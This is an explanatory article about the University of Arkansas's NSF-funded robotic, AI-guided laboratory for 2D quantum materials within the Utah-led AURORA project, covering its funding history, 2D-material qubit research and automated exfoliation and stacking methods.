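# The University of Arkansas's robot-run AI laboratory for quantum materials

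## What did Arkansas receive, and what is it meant to build?

At a University of Arkansas laboratory in Fayetteville, researchers use robots to make crystals a few atoms thick, in the hope that some of them will improve quantum devices. In October 2026 the university announced $3.4 million to extend the laboratory from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of basic research outside medicine (*Robots and AI Could Speed Search for Quantum Materials*, 2026). The plan is to add artificial intelligence that helps decide what to make, and to let researchers elsewhere run the machines over the internet.

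Arkansas receives the grant through AURORA (the Autonomous Utah Resource for Open Research Automation), a larger project that the University of Utah leads. The laboratory already existed as the Arkansas part of MonArk, a "quantum foundry" that Arkansas and Montana State University set up in 2021 to automate work on these very thin crystals.

### The basic terms

A qubit is the basic unit of a quantum computer, as the bit is of an ordinary one. A bit is either 0 or 1, while a qubit can be in a superposition of the two, which physicists write as a|0⟩ + b|1⟩. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |a|² and 1 with probability |b|². The University of Arkansas compares a qubit to a spinning coin that has not yet landed. The comparison conveys the uncertainty, but a qubit in superposition has no definite value, whereas a spinning coin has a definite orientation at every moment.

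A 2D material is a crystal one or a few atomic layers thick. Graphene's layer is a single sheet of carbon atoms, but a layer can be more than one atom deep. In molybdenum disulfide, each layer is three atoms deep, with a sheet of metal atoms between two sheets of sulfur. Hugh Churchill, the physicist who leads the Arkansas work, says in the University of Arkansas' *Material Gains* (2026) that these materials are of interest because their properties change at this thickness, "sometimes dramatically", and new properties may have new uses.

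Researchers usually obtain such crystals by exfoliation, which means peeling thin pieces off a layered crystal, most often with adhesive tape. This works because atoms bond strongly within a layer but only weakly between layers. Physicists first isolated graphene with tape in 2004.

Each small piece that comes away is called a flake, and a flake one layer thick is a monolayer. Flakes vary in size and thickness, and finding ones with the right thickness and shape means sorting through hundreds, according to *Advances and opportunities for automated robotic preparation of 2D materials and fabrication* (Davari, Duong and colleagues, 2026), a review by members of MonArk.

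Researchers call a stack of 2D layers a van der Waals heterostructure, after the weak force that holds the layers together. The layers may be of the same material or different ones, and the twist angle, which is the rotation between two neighbouring layers, can change how electrons behave in the stack. Researchers began making these stacks about 15 years ago, when they first laid a graphene sheet on hexagonal boron nitride. Davari and colleagues write that people have done the vast majority of the stacking by hand.

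In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses an experiment, machines carry it out, and the software uses the result to choose the next one. A robot that only repeats the same tape-peeling routine is automated but not self-driving, because a person still decides what it peels and what to do with the flakes.

A cloud laboratory lets people operate its instruments over the internet, much as they rent computing time in a distant data centre. AURORA's planners want a laboratory that is both cloud-based and self-driving. The two don't always go together, since a physicist could direct a remote robot step by step, and a self-driving laboratory could have no outside users.

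### The terms of the award

The recipient is the Arkansas Materials Institute, a new body at the university that coordinates research and training in materials science. The University of Arkansas' *Arkansas Materials Institute* lists fields including quantum materials, electronics, energy, biosystems and hardware for AI. Churchill directs the institute.

The $3.4 million is a subgrant, meaning that Utah, the lead institution, holds the federal award and passes part of it to Arkansas. Utah's project, AURORA, has $20 million over four years, so Arkansas's share is 17 per cent. Arkansas announced the subgrant on 13 October 2026 without giving its start date, end date or award number, so it may not cover exactly the same four years.

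NSF must have chosen the project before October, between the proposal deadline and Utah's announcement eight months later. Full proposals were due on 20 November 2025 under the programme's call, NSF's *Test Bed*. On 22 July 2026, the University of Utah announced AURORA as one of 20 laboratories in the national Programmable Cloud Laboratory (PCL) Test Bed, in *U Selected for Elite National Network of AI-driven 'Cloud Laboratories'* (2026).

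As for what the money will build, Arkansas describes it as robot-controlled, AI-enhanced research infrastructure, which could cover a good deal. The University of Utah's *AURORA (Autonomous Utah Resource for Open Research Automation)* is more specific about the project as a whole. The finished system is to take a material through these stages:

- exfoliation, to produce the flakes
- optical characterization, which means examining the flakes with light to find the useful ones
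- stacking
- fabrication of a device from the stack
- transport measurements, meaning tests of how current flows through the device, at cryogenic temperatures
- archiving of the data

The results then go back to AI models that help decide what to build next.

The University of Utah says it wants all this in one system to make devices more reproducible. Devices that should be identical, even ones from the same laboratory, routinely behave differently, and the university attributes this to how much of the fabrication people do by hand. Machines that standardize each step and log every setting should make the differences smaller, or at least easier to trace. The logs would also be used to train the AI models.

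The team plans to use the Arkansas laboratory to test new instruments and control software before Utah puts them into regular service. Arkansas will not build a complete second copy of this system for outside users. Neither university has said in its announcement how the $3.4 million is divided among equipment, software and salaries, so it is hard to tell how much new hardware Arkansas will get.

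### People and partners

Taylor Sparks, a professor of materials science and engineering at Utah, directs AURORA. Utah names five other leaders, four of them from its faculty: Mike Kirby for AI, Rob Ricci for data, Vikram Deshpande for science and Nicholas Borys for automation. Churchill, the only one from outside the university, is the lead for both industry and characterization (measuring what a material or device does).

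The two universities differ on who leads the AI work. Arkansas says that Khoa Luu, an associate professor of electrical engineering and computer science there, "leads AURORA's AI team". Utah names Kirby, a professor in its Kahlert School of Computing, as AI lead and does not mention Luu. Both could be true if Kirby oversees AI across the project and Luu runs the group that develops it, or if each leads the work on his own campus. Neither university explains how the two divide the work. Luu has worked on machine learning for MonArk since its founding.

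Both universities name Johns Hopkins University and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a Department of Energy laboratory in California, as the other academic collaborators. Utah also lists four industry partners: the Southwest Advanced Prototyping Hub, Atomic Sandwiches, nOhm Devices and NTS Innovations. It does not say what each will contribute.

### MonArk before AURORA

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) originally awarded $20 million over six years for the MonArk Quantum Foundry, which Montana State and Arkansas would operate jointly (*NSF announces award for MonArk Quantum Foundry*, 17 August 2021). A foundry here is a facility that develops materials and prototype devices and shares them, along with its methods, with other researchers. MonArk was the second that NSF funded under this programme, after one at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Most of its outside collaborators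 were in states such as Kansas, Wyoming and North Dakota, which qualify for an NSF scheme for places that have historically won little federal research money.

Roughly $10.6 million of the grant was for research at Arkansas, according to the University of Arkansas' *MonArk NSF Quantum Foundry Established With $20 Million Grant*. Yves Idzerda, a dean at Montana State, became director. The associate directors were Borys for Montana State, where he then worked, and Churchill for Arkansas. Each campus was to build a "pipeline", a sequence of partly robotic steps for making and stacking 2D materials. Churchill's part of the design covered stacking, lithography (the patterning of circuits onto a chip) and the packaging of finished devices. His colleague Jin Hu would grow the bulk crystals that the flakes come from, and Salvador Barraza-Lopez would lead the theory.

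Some of AURORA's goals were already in that plan, five years before the new award. The founders wanted to speed up fabrication so that a large community of researchers could request devices from the foundry or use its tools to measure their own samples. Luu was to co-lead the machine learning and advise on designing the database so that machine-learning software could use it. The Montana television station KXLF reported that David Dickensheets, an electrical engineer at Montana State, would direct an open-source network to spread the foundry's technical advances.

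In February 2022, NSF added $2.2 million to bring two more campuses into MonArk, the University of Arkansas at Pine Bluff and the South Dakota School of Mines and Technology, according to *NSF Partners with White House on Quantum Workforce* (2022) in the trade publication Photonics. This is consistent with the record at HigherGov, a site that republishes federal spending data, which puts NSF's total commitment to MonArk at $22.2 million by July 2023. The record lists Montana State as the recipient and the award's term as 15 September 2021 to 31 August 2027.

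Under the rules of MonArk's original programme, NSF commits to six years of funding and may renew a foundry once, for six more years, after a rigorous review. Neither Arkansas nor Utah mentioned a renewal when announcing AURORA. If AURORA's four years began in 2026, they will end in 2030, and the Arkansas laboratory could work for about three of those years without its founding grant.

Churchill also held a much smaller NSF award, $50,000 from July 2025 to June 2026, to study whether robot-made 2D layers and stacks have a commercial market. According to the abstract of the *I-Corps* project, the difficulty of making such thin layers had so far prevented commercial applications.

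### How the foundry came to have a base in Utah

Montana State and Arkansas founded MonArk, but in July 2026 Utah described MonArk as part of Utah's College of Science, based in the Borys Lab, and called the Arkansas laboratory a "companion" facility. Borys's career largely explains this description.

Borys earned his doctorate in physics at the University of Utah in 2011. He stayed in the same laboratory as a postdoctoral researcher, then spent five years at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, now one of AURORA's partners, before joining Montana State. There he co-led the team that established MonArk and ran its daily operations, according to the University of Utah's alumni profile, *Nick Borys*. He was still at Montana State in March 2024, when he presented the foundry's automated pipelines at a meeting of the American Physical Society (Borys 2024, *2D Quantum Materials Pipelines for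 automated production of 2D heterostructures*).

About a year later he was back in Salt Lake City. The University of Utah physics department's magazine, *Spectrum 2024* (2024), introduced him as a new faculty member in an issue that includes news from March 2025 despite its title. His group there was already developing robots to peel crystals, find the pieces that are thin enough and stack them. The magazine called the robots "currently slow" but an important first step.

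So the Utah branch seems to have formed around one of the foundry's founders after he changed jobs. Its formal status is less clear. In August 2026 Davari and colleagues, including Borys and Churchill, listed Borys under both Montana State and Utah and gave a Utah address for correspondence. Montana State's website describes MonArk as a programme it leads jointly with Arkansas. The federal record lists Bozeman, Montana, as the primary place of work, but it was last updated in July 2023, before the move. None of this suggests that NSF transferred the foundry or its grant to Utah, and Utah does not claim that it did.

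Neither university names Montana State, which founded MonArk with Arkansas, as an AURORA partner. The new project joins Arkansas to the institution where the associate director from Montana State now works.

### What is new

Much of the equipment already existed. The Arkansas laboratory had an automated exfoliator with a roll-to-roll system for handling the tape, which the Arkansas Research Alliance's *MonArk NSF Quantum Foundry* lists among the facility's instruments. Davari and colleagues found that only a few groups had reported formal efforts to automate exfoliation. Outside researchers could already apply to use the facility, and some could get vouchers towards the cost. Utah had Borys's robots and CloudLab, a computing platform that more than 20,000 researchers have used remotely. AURORA's planners intend to build on CloudLab's experience of giving outsiders access to shared machines.

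The award is meant to pay for two connections between these pieces. The first is remote control, so that a researcher in Little Rock or Fort Smith (Luu's examples) could run the robots without travelling to them. The second is a feedback loop in which AI models use the measurements from one device to propose the next, which the laboratory needs to be self-driving rather than only automated.

Utah sometimes describes the connected system in the present tense, as though it were already running. The team was more cautious in its August 2026 scientific review, a month after Utah's announcement. There, Davari and colleagues described AI-driven fabrication tools as a new generation that they expected to emerge from current work.

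The new grant gives Arkansas less money than the old one. The 2021 grant of $10.6 million comes to nearly $1.8 million a year over six years. The new $3.4 million comes to $850,000 a year if Arkansas receives it over AURORA's full four years, which is about right for extending a laboratory but would be a small budget for starting one.

The University of Utah also calls AURORA "first of its kind", but that needs some qualification. In May 2026 a different team, including members at the University of Michigan and Japan's National Institute for Materials Science, introduced a closed-loop system designed to make 2D crystals, stacks and devices without human intervention. The team described it in *Qumus* (2026) and also called it a first. AURORA's better claim to novelty is the plan to let outside researchers use such a system over the internet.

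## Why look for quantum devices in crystals a few atoms thick?

Physicists can change how a layered crystal behaves by altering the number of layers or the angle between them, without changing its chemical make-up. Some of these crystals are superconductors and others are very clean insulators, and superconducting qubits need both kinds of material. But so far, the best qubits with 2D parts perform much worse than the best ones that use ordinary metal films, and researchers have trouble making the same 2D device twice.

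### How thickness changes a crystal

Molybdenum disulfide is a semiconductor. Its electrons fill one range of energies, the valence band, and need a minimum amount of extra energy to reach the next range, the conduction band, where they can carry a current. This minimum is the band gap, which physicists measure in electronvolts (eV). It largely determines what light the material absorbs and emits.

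A thick crystal of molybdenum disulfide has a band gap of 1.29 eV, the energy of infrared light. In *Atomically thin MoS2*, Mak, Lee and colleagues (2010) peeled flakes one to six layers thick. They found a gap of about 1.6 eV in two layers and 1.90 eV, the energy of red light, in a monolayer. They determined the monolayer's value from the light it emitted. Freeing an electron completely takes somewhat more energy, because the electron and the vacancy it leaves behind attract each other.

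The gap grows because electrons behave as waves, so confining them to a thinner space raises their energy. For an electron of mass m in a box of thickness d, the lowest possible energy is h²/(8md²), where h is Planck's constant, so halving the thickness quadruples the energy. Thickness and mass matter in much the same way in a real crystal, but the relevant mass is the electron's "effective" mass, which describes how easily it moves from layer to layer.

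The effective mass also explains why a monolayer glows. In a thick crystal, an electron that crosses the smallest gap must change its momentum as well as its energy. Physicists call such a gap indirect. Light carries almost no momentum, so a vibration of the crystal must make up the difference, and the material hardly emits any light. The crystal also has a direct gap of about 1.8 eV, which an electron can cross without changing its momentum.

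Thinning the crystal raises the indirect gap more than the direct gap because the effective masses at the indirect gap are far smaller, only about half that of a free electron. Mak and colleagues saw the indirect gap rise by more than 0.6 eV and the direct gap by only 0.1 eV, so the direct gap is the smaller of the two in a monolayer. The monolayer emitted light more than 1,000 times as efficiently as the thick crystal, but it still emitted only about four photons for every 1,000 it absorbed.

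A two-layer flake is therefore a different semiconductor from a one-layer flake, so a laboratory that miscounts the layers ends up with the wrong material. The number of layers matters in graphene too. A single layer has no band gap, but an electric field can open one in a double layer, which lets physicists trap single electrons in it.

### What stacking and twisting add

When engineers grow one ordinary crystal on another, the spacing of the atoms has to match closely or the upper crystal strains and cracks. The layers in a van der Waals stack bond so weakly that their spacing doesn't need to match, so researchers can stack superconductors, insulators and semiconductors in any order. The first stacks put graphene on boron nitride, whose atomically flat surface let current flow through the graphene much better.

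Twisting changes the electrons' behaviour more radically. Two identical grids of atoms stacked at a slight angle form a larger repeating pattern, called a moiré pattern, like the bands that appear when two net curtains overlap. The pattern repeats over a distance L = a/(2 sin(θ/2)), where θ is the twist angle and a is the repeat distance of the original crystal. For graphene, a is 0.246 nanometres, so a twist of 1.1 degrees makes L about 13 nanometres, roughly 50 times a.

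In 2018 physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found that two graphene sheets twisted to about this angle can carry current without resistance, or superconduct, at temperatures just above absolute zero, though neither sheet does so alone. At this "magic angle" the moiré pattern produces flat bands, in which an electron's energy hardly depends on its momentum. The electrons' behavior then depends largely on how they repel each other, and little on their energy of motion. Physicists can turn the same stack from an insulator into a superconductor by using a voltage to add or remove electrons. They have not yet settled why the electrons pair up to superconduct.

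Moiré stacks are also convenient to experiment on. Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *Roadmap* that the stacks' characteristic energies are around a thousandth of an electronvolt, large enough for their effects to survive in a cryogenic refrigerator and small enough to adjust with a modest voltage. Physicists hope to use the stacks as quantum simulators, which are materials whose electrons behave according to equations that ordinary computers cannot solve. These simulators need no qubits, so a laboratory that makes twisted stacks could help quantum research even if nobody builds a good qubit from one.

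### How a material limits a qubit

A qubit in state 1 usually has more energy than one in state 0, and it eventually loses that energy to its surroundings. The relaxation time, T₁, describes how quickly this happens. The chance that the qubit is still in state 1 after a time t is e^(−t/T₁), or 37 per cent after one relaxation time.

The coherence time, T₂, describes how long a superposition lasts. In a superposition a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, the two parts keep a definite phase, like two clocks whose hands stay a fixed angle apart. Disturbances that shift the qubit's frequency make the phase drift unpredictably until the superposition is useless. The two times are related by

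1/T₂ = 1/(2T₁) + 1/T_φ

where T_φ is the time the phase would last if the qubit never lost energy. T₂ can therefore be at most twice T₁.

Physicists commonly measure a qubit's coherence time in two ways. A Ramsey measurement leaves the qubit alone between two pulses. A Hahn echo adds a pulse halfway between them to reverse the effect of slow drifts. If the coherence time is much longer with the echo, slow noise is the main cause of coherence loss in the Ramsey measurement.

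Materials shorten these times in two main ways, one of which is energy loss in defects. In a disordered solid, such as the oxide that forms on aluminium, some atoms or charges can flip between two positions. A defect like this can absorb the qubit's energy if its flipping energy matches the qubit's. Engineers express the resulting loss as a "loss tangent", tan δ. If a qubit of frequency f stores all its electrical energy in one insulator, T₁ = 1/(2πf tan δ). With a loss tangent of five millionths and a frequency of 4 gigahertz, T₁ is about 8 microseconds.

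The other is charge noise, which mainly harms coherence. Stray charges hop in and out of traps in nearby insulators and at the boundaries between materials, and the changing electric field shifts the qubit's frequency.

### 2D materials in superconducting qubits

The most common superconducting qubit, the transmon, combines a capacitor with a Josephson junction. Berkeley Lab describes the junction as two superconductors sandwiching an insulator so thin that pairs of electrons can tunnel through it. The capacitor takes up most of the space because designers spread it over hundreds of micrometres so that little of the electric field passes through lossy surfaces. But large capacitors limit how many qubits fit on a chip and can disturb neighbouring qubits.

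A 2D insulator with few defects could allow a much smaller capacitor. To test this, Wang, Yamoah and colleagues (2021), in *Hexagonal Boron Nitride (hBN) as a Low-loss Dielectric for Superconducting Quantum Circuits*, placed 10 to 30 nanometres of boron nitride between two flakes of niobium diselenide, a layered superconductor. They connected these capacitors to ordinary aluminium junctions and put a conventional aluminium qubit on the same chip for comparison. The new capacitor was about 250 times smaller, but the best qubit that used one had a shorter average relaxation time, 17.9 microseconds compared with 49.0 for the aluminium qubit.

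Other groups have since built the whole qubit from 2D materials. They make the junction large enough to act as its own capacitor, a design called a merged-element transmon. In *Coherent and compact van der Waals transmon qubits*, Balgley, Park and colleagues (2025) used niobium diselenide for the superconductor and tungsten diselenide, a semiconductor, for the barrier. Their barriers could be about ten times as thick as aluminium oxide ones, and the junctions covered only 8 to 24 square micrometres. They also measured capacitors with the same layers and found similar losses, which suggests the qubits were losing energy in the layered junction itself.

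Nine months later, *An All-van-der-Waals Qubit* (Park, Zaman and colleagues, 2026) reported a much longer-lived version with a barrier of two or three layers of boron nitride. The table compares the three experiments with a leading conventional design from *2D transmons with lifetimes and coherence times exceeding 1 millisecond* (Bland, Bahrami and colleagues, 2025). The "2D" in that title refers to the circuit's flat layout. The qubits are made of tantalum films on silicon, with aluminium junctions, and contain no 2D materials.

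| Experiment | 2D part | Average relaxation time | Average coherence time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, best fixed-frequency qubit | Capacitor | 17.9 µs | 17.2 µs (Ramsey) |
| Balgley and colleagues, best of four | Whole qubit | 1.67 µs | 0.92 µs (Ramsey), 3.29 µs (echo) |
| Park and colleagues, one qubit | Whole qubit | 55 µs | 1.9 µs (Ramsey), 21 µs (echo) |
| Bland and colleagues, 45 qubits | None | 450 µs | Usually longer than the relaxation time with the cleanest junctions (echo) |

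In 2019 a transmon with a graphene junction had a relaxation time of about 36 nanoseconds, according to Yan and colleagues, and the 2026 figure is about 1,500 times longer. Park and colleagues call their coherence times comparable to those of conventional aluminium qubits. This is fair for relaxation, since the aluminium qubit in the 2021 experiment averaged 49 microseconds.

The tantalum qubits are a harder test for the 2D qubit from 2026, and the relaxation times in the table understate the gap. For a given loss tangent, a qubit with a lower frequency keeps its energy for longer, and the 2D qubit runs at only 2 gigahertz. Multiplying T₁ by 2πf corrects for this and gives the quality factor, a measure of how little energy the qubit loses per cycle. The quality factor is about 690,000 for the 2D qubit and averages 9.7 million for the tantalum ones, a difference of about fourteenfold, compared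 with eightfold for the relaxation times.

The short Ramsey time looks easier to fix. Park and colleagues traced it to charge noise, particularly stray unpaired electrons that tunnel across the junction and shift the qubit's frequency. When the background charge drifted to a value where these jumps had little effect, the Ramsey time rose to about 6 microseconds. A larger junction should make the qubit less sensitive to charge. The echo time is more puzzling, since it is far below the limit of twice the relaxation time and did not depend strongly on the background charge. The group suspects defects in or near the barrier but has not shown that they are responsible.

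### Single electrons in bilayer graphene

Another approach is to store a qubit in one electron, or in one hole (a missing electron, which behaves like a positive charge). Voltages on tiny metal gates trap the particle in a region called a quantum dot. Graphene is attractive for this because about 99 per cent of natural carbon nuclei are non-magnetic, so few random magnetic fields disturb the particle's spin. The particle also has a property called its valley, which is the group of momentum states, out of two, that it occupies.

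*Spin-Valley Protected Kramers Pair in Bilayer Graphene* (Denisov, Reckova and colleagues at ETH Zurich, 2024) reports a relaxation time of 38 seconds for a hole moving between two states that differ in both spin and valley. That is about 100 times longer than when only the spin has to flip, because the hole must flip both at once, which rarely happens. The group could also tell the energy levels apart in a single measurement with more than 99 per cent fidelity.

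Thirty-eight seconds is nearly 700,000 times the relaxation time of the best all-2D superconducting qubit, but that doesn't make this a better qubit, because a state can keep its energy for a long time and still lose its phase almost at once. In December 2025 Yan and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured spin or valley coherence times in bilayer graphene dots, and that it was still unclear how to control the valley coherently. There is reason for caution, because physicists have made spin-valley qubits in carbon nanotubes, but the coherence lasted only tens of nanoseconds, most likely because of charge noise and disorder, according to *Valleytronics in 2D Materials Roadmap* (2026).

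Bilayer graphene should be cleaner than a nanotube, and two experiments in 2026 measured its charge noise. *Low-Frequency Charge Noise in Bilayer Graphene Quantum Dots* (Richter, Ruckriegel and colleagues, 2026) reports a typical level of 1.16 microelectronvolts per square-root hertz at 1 hertz, within the range of 0.1 to 10 usually found for dots in silicon, germanium and gallium arsenide. *Probing charge noise in bilayer graphene quantum dots by Landau-Zener-Stückelberg-Majorana spectroscopy* (Hecker, Möller and colleagues, 2026) covers 4 to 10 gigahertz and also reports noise similar to that in other semiconductors. The researchers attributed this high-frequency noise to heat in the wiring or vibrations in the crystal, and ruled out hopping charges as the main cause at these frequencies.

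So bilayer graphene is about as quiet as its competitors, but not obviously quieter. That is encouraging for a material that researchers stack in ordinary air. Richter and colleagues offer two explanations. The graphene and boron nitride may be so inert that they make up for the dirtier assembly, or all these devices may share a bigger source of noise, such as the oxide between their metal gates. In the second case, cleaner stacking would not help much until someone replaced the oxide.

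Charge noise would do the most harm to a qubit that stores information in the particle's position. *Two-Dimensional Materials toward CMOS-Compatible Scalable Quantum Hardware* (2026) gives coherence times of 400 to 500 picoseconds (less than a billionth of a second) for charge in a bilayer graphene double dot. Information stored in the particle's spin or valley should be better protected.

### The competition

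Conventional materials have been improving at the same time. *New material platform for superconducting transmon qubits* (Place, 2020) replaced niobium with tantalum and reported relaxation times above 0.3 milliseconds. *Transmon qubit with relaxation time exceeding 0.5 milliseconds* (2021) compared the same design in niobium, aluminium and tantalum, and tantalum again did best. Bland and colleagues then replaced the sapphire underneath with very pure silicon. Their best single measurement was 1.68 milliseconds, and their average was 0.45 milliseconds. One operation on such a qubit can take 40 nanoseconds, so the average allows about 11,000 operations. The best all-2D qubit would have time for about 1,400 at that speed.

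Berkeley Lab, one of AURORA's partners, has a robotic tool for making Josephson junctions that works with aluminium, niobium, titanium and hafnium. Some leading quantum computers avoid most of this competition by using individual ions or atoms as qubits, held by electric fields or lasers.

The main advantages of 2D materials over metal films are their small size and variety. Niobium diselenide, for instance, stays superconducting up to about 7 kelvin, compared with 1.2 for aluminium, so qubits that use it might work at higher temperatures. Yan and colleagues rate conventional superconducting qubits ahead on lifetime and manufacturing, and 2D ones ahead on the range of materials and the potential for miniaturization. They suggest the two could work together in the near term.

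Direct-current measurements may also make it practical to search through many 2D stacks quickly. In one earlier device, such measurements on similar junctions predicted the finished qubit's frequency to within 10 per cent. Yan and colleagues conclude that these measurements could screen new materials before anyone builds a qubit. AURORA's planned sequence ends with measurements of this general kind. However, frequency is easier to predict than lifetime, and a stack with the right frequency may still lose its energy too fast to be useful.

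### Devices that should be identical but are not

The University of Utah gives irreproducible devices as a main reason for building AURORA, and the qubit experiments show how much devices can vary. The four qubits that Balgley and colleagues built had relaxation times from 0.20 to 1.67 microseconds. Their designs differed, so the comparison isn't controlled, but the losses showed no trend with the junction's area, thickness or frequency. The group thinks contamination during fabrication is the likely cause. Wang and colleagues' qubits varied roughly tenfold in quality factor, again with no clear link to the capacitors' dimensions.

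The 45 tantalum qubits, spread over nine chips, were much more alike. Their relaxation times averaged 0.45 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 0.18 milliseconds. Park and colleagues, by contrast, based their main results on one qubit chosen from several devices. They measured it many times, which shows that it works but not how often the recipe would produce another like it.

Twisted stacks are also sensitive to small errors in the twist angle. The number of moiré cells in a given area grows roughly with the square of the angle, so an error of a tenth of a degree at 1.1 degrees changes the number by nearly a fifth. A different voltage is then needed to bring the electrons to the same state, and further from the magic angle the superconductivity may disappear. The angle can also vary within one stack. *Macroscopic uniform 2D moiré superlattices with controllable angles* (Zaborski, Majchrzak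 and colleagues, 2024) lists uneven angles among the faults of conventional stacking, along with contamination, tiny samples and layers that tend to untwist when heated.

Researchers have worried about reproducibility for some time. In 2022 Lau, Bockrath and colleagues published *Reproducibility in the Fabrication and Physics of Moiré Materials* in *Nature*. *Recommendations and tools to enable reproducibility in 2D materials research* (2024) argued that 2D research as a whole has a "reproducibility gap" between much of the science and its potential uses. In late 2025 Yan and colleagues put variation between samples first among the obstacles to moiré simulators and attributed it to uneven angles, uncontrolled strain and disorder. They added that only a limited number of groups could make the most demanding devices. *Materials for Quantum Information Science* (2026) calls the twist angle an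 "artisanal" variable that has to become a controlled part of manufacturing.

Robots are one possible answer, and Davari and colleagues argue that they would also make many-layer stacks practical, since a person is very unlikely to complete one by hand. Another is to stop assembling small flakes. Zaborski and colleagues made much larger and more uniform twisted samples from several materials, including graphene and boron nitride. Others have grown twisted layers directly from vapour, but the single-crystal regions are only about 10 micrometres across, according to *The 2D Materials Roadmap* (2025).

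Better assembly would not remove all the variation, because some of it appears within a single finished device. The relaxation time of the 2026 all-2D qubit changed each time the researchers warmed and recooled it, as also happens with conventional qubits. Richter and colleagues found that the noise in a graphene dot differed between repeated measurements under the same settings, which they attributed to trapped charges rearranging over time. To learn whether a change in the recipe improves a device, a laboratory will have to make several copies and measure each one repeatedly.

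## How do robots peel and stack these crystals?

Robots peel and stack 2D materials much as people do, with adhesive tape and a sticky stamp. Engineers have automated each of the main steps, but most of their machines still need someone to load the tape, carry samples between instruments or check an alignment. The number of good flakes that come off the tape and the exact twist angle of the finished stack also remain hard to control.

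### Peeling by hand

*Anomalous Lattice Vibrations of Single and Few-Layer MoS2* (2010) describes a typical method of peeling crystals by hand. The researchers put a small piece of molybdenum disulfide on adhesive tape, then repeatedly folded and unfolded the tape to split the crystal into thinner pieces. They pressed the tape onto a silicon chip thinly coated with oxide, rubbed it gently and pulled it away. Some of the flakes left on the chip were monolayers, 1 to 10 micrometres across.

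Each fold roughly doubles the area of tape that the crystal covers. Courtney, Pendharkar and colleagues (2024) report in *Automated Tabletop Exfoliation and Identification of Monolayer Graphene Flakes* that eight folds can spread 9 square millimetres of graphite over 25 square centimetres. They model each fold as splitting the layers in a fixed ratio. If the layers split evenly, eight folds would turn a crystal of 10,000 layers into pieces 39 layers thick, and none would be a monolayer. With a ratio of nine to one, the pieces would range from about 4,300 layers down to one. Real crystals split unevenly, so every tape carries a mixture of thicknesses.

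Pulling the tape off the chip splits the flakes once more. Monolayers mostly come from the bottom of thicker flakes, so they are often clean even when the tape leaves glue nearby. The researcher then has to find the monolayers under a microscope, though software increasingly does this.

### Picking up and stacking

The usual tool for stacking is a clear stamp made of silicone rubber with a thin plastic coating. The plastic's grip depends on its temperature, and particularly on whether it is above its glass transition, the point at which it softens. The best way to build a stack of more than two layers is the van der Waals pickup method, which works like this:

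1. Lower the stamp onto the first flake, usually boron nitride, and lift it off its chip. This flake will be the top of the stack.
2. Look through the stamp to line up the first flake with the second, and rotate one of them to set the twist angle.
3. Bring the two flakes into contact. The van der Waals force between them is strong enough to lift the second flake off its chip.
4. Repeat with each further flake, so that the stack grows downwards from the stamp.
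5. Press the stack onto its final chip and heat the plastic until it lets go.
6. Wash the remaining plastic off the top with a solvent.

In *Autonomous robotic searching and assembly of two-dimensional crystals*, Masubuchi, Morimoto and colleagues (2018) used a plastic that softens at 90°C. They picked up flakes at 80°C, each time keeping the stamp in contact for 20 seconds and limiting the force to 0.3 newtons, about the weight of 30 grams, to avoid breaking the crystals. They released the finished stack at 185°C, then dissolved the plastic in chloroform.

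In this method, the plastic touches only the top of the first flake, so it doesn't dirty the faces that meet inside the stack. Those faces also start out fairly clean, since peeling has usually just split them from a thicker crystal.

If a researcher instead built a five-layer stack on the chip, using the stamp to put down one flake at a time, the second flake would make clean contact with the first, but the stamp would leave residue on its upper surface. The third flake would trap that residue, and the same would happen at every later step. Only one of the four internal contacts would be clean, compared with all four in the pickup method. Washing each flake before adding the next does not solve the problem, because most cleaning leaves some plastic behind and the solvent can add dirt.

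Clean surfaces can still trap bubbles. Davari and colleagues describe a plastic-free stamp that leaves almost no bubbles. It is a flexible silicon nitride membrane with a gold film about 0.65 nanometres thick. But a laboratory would need to adjust the thickness of the gold to suit each new crystal.

To make a twisted stack of one material, researchers often tear or laser-cut a single flake in two. The halves start with the same crystal orientation, so rotating one by 1.1 degrees before stacking should give a twist of 1.1 degrees. With two different materials, researchers need to determine each crystal's orientation separately. They can use its response to polarized light or, less reliably, its straight edges.

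Every pickup can tear a flake or lose the stack. If each pickup fails with probability p, the chance of completing N in a row is (1 − p)^N. Masubuchi and colleagues took 6 per cent as an optimistic failure rate for a well-trained person. At that rate, a person would complete a 29-flake stack about 17 per cent of the time, or once in six attempts on average. A robot makes such stacks practical only if it fails less often, or if each attempt takes so little effort that failures don't matter.

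### What a peeling robot controls

A peeling robot can hold constant several factors that vary from person to person. Courtney and colleagues built a tabletop machine called the eXfoliator, which presses the tape onto a silicon wafer, heats it and peels it off. They compared its settings with typical ones for peeling by hand.

| Setting | eXfoliator's range | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure on the tape | 0.4 to 40 kilopascals | 1 to 10 kilopascals |
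| Temperature | 25 to 200°C | 90°C |
| Peeling speed | 1 micrometre to 1.2 centimetres per second | 1 millimetre per second |
| Angle between tape and wafer | 60 to 170 degrees | 30 to 170 degrees |

Courtney and colleagues think that heat acts mainly on the glue, which flows more easily when warm and makes better contact with the flakes. The thermal energy at about 127°C is only 25 thousandths of an electronvolt, too little to loosen the crystal's layers. In graphite, 40 to 60 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom hold the layers together. Pressure and a longer wait should also improve the glue's contact with the flakes. Peeling speed probably matters because the glue responds differently to fast and slow pulling. The angle changes how much of the force slides the layers sideways and how much pulls them apart.

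Kobayashi and colleagues tested two of these settings with a simple machine made from off-the-shelf parts. According to Davari and colleagues, the monolayers were largest, on average, at an angle of 60 degrees and a speed of 0.014 centimetres per minute (about 2.3 micrometres per second). Peeling one centimetre at that speed takes more than an hour. This was the machine's slowest speed, so an even slower peel might produce larger ones. The angle is not directly comparable with the eXfoliator's because Kobayashi and colleagues measured it from a line perpendicular to the chip, which means their tape was at 30 degrees to the surface.

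The eXfoliator results are less encouraging for anyone seeking an ideal recipe. Courtney and colleagues made 33 wafers of graphene flakes at three temperatures and four speeds. They kept the pressure constant, and the angle swept from 60 to 80 degrees during each peel. They counted a monolayer as useful if it was free of thicker material and larger than 200 square micrometres. The wafers averaged 11 useful monolayers each, with a standard deviation of 5. About three per wafer were larger than 400 square micrometres, the size the group prefers for twisted stacks.

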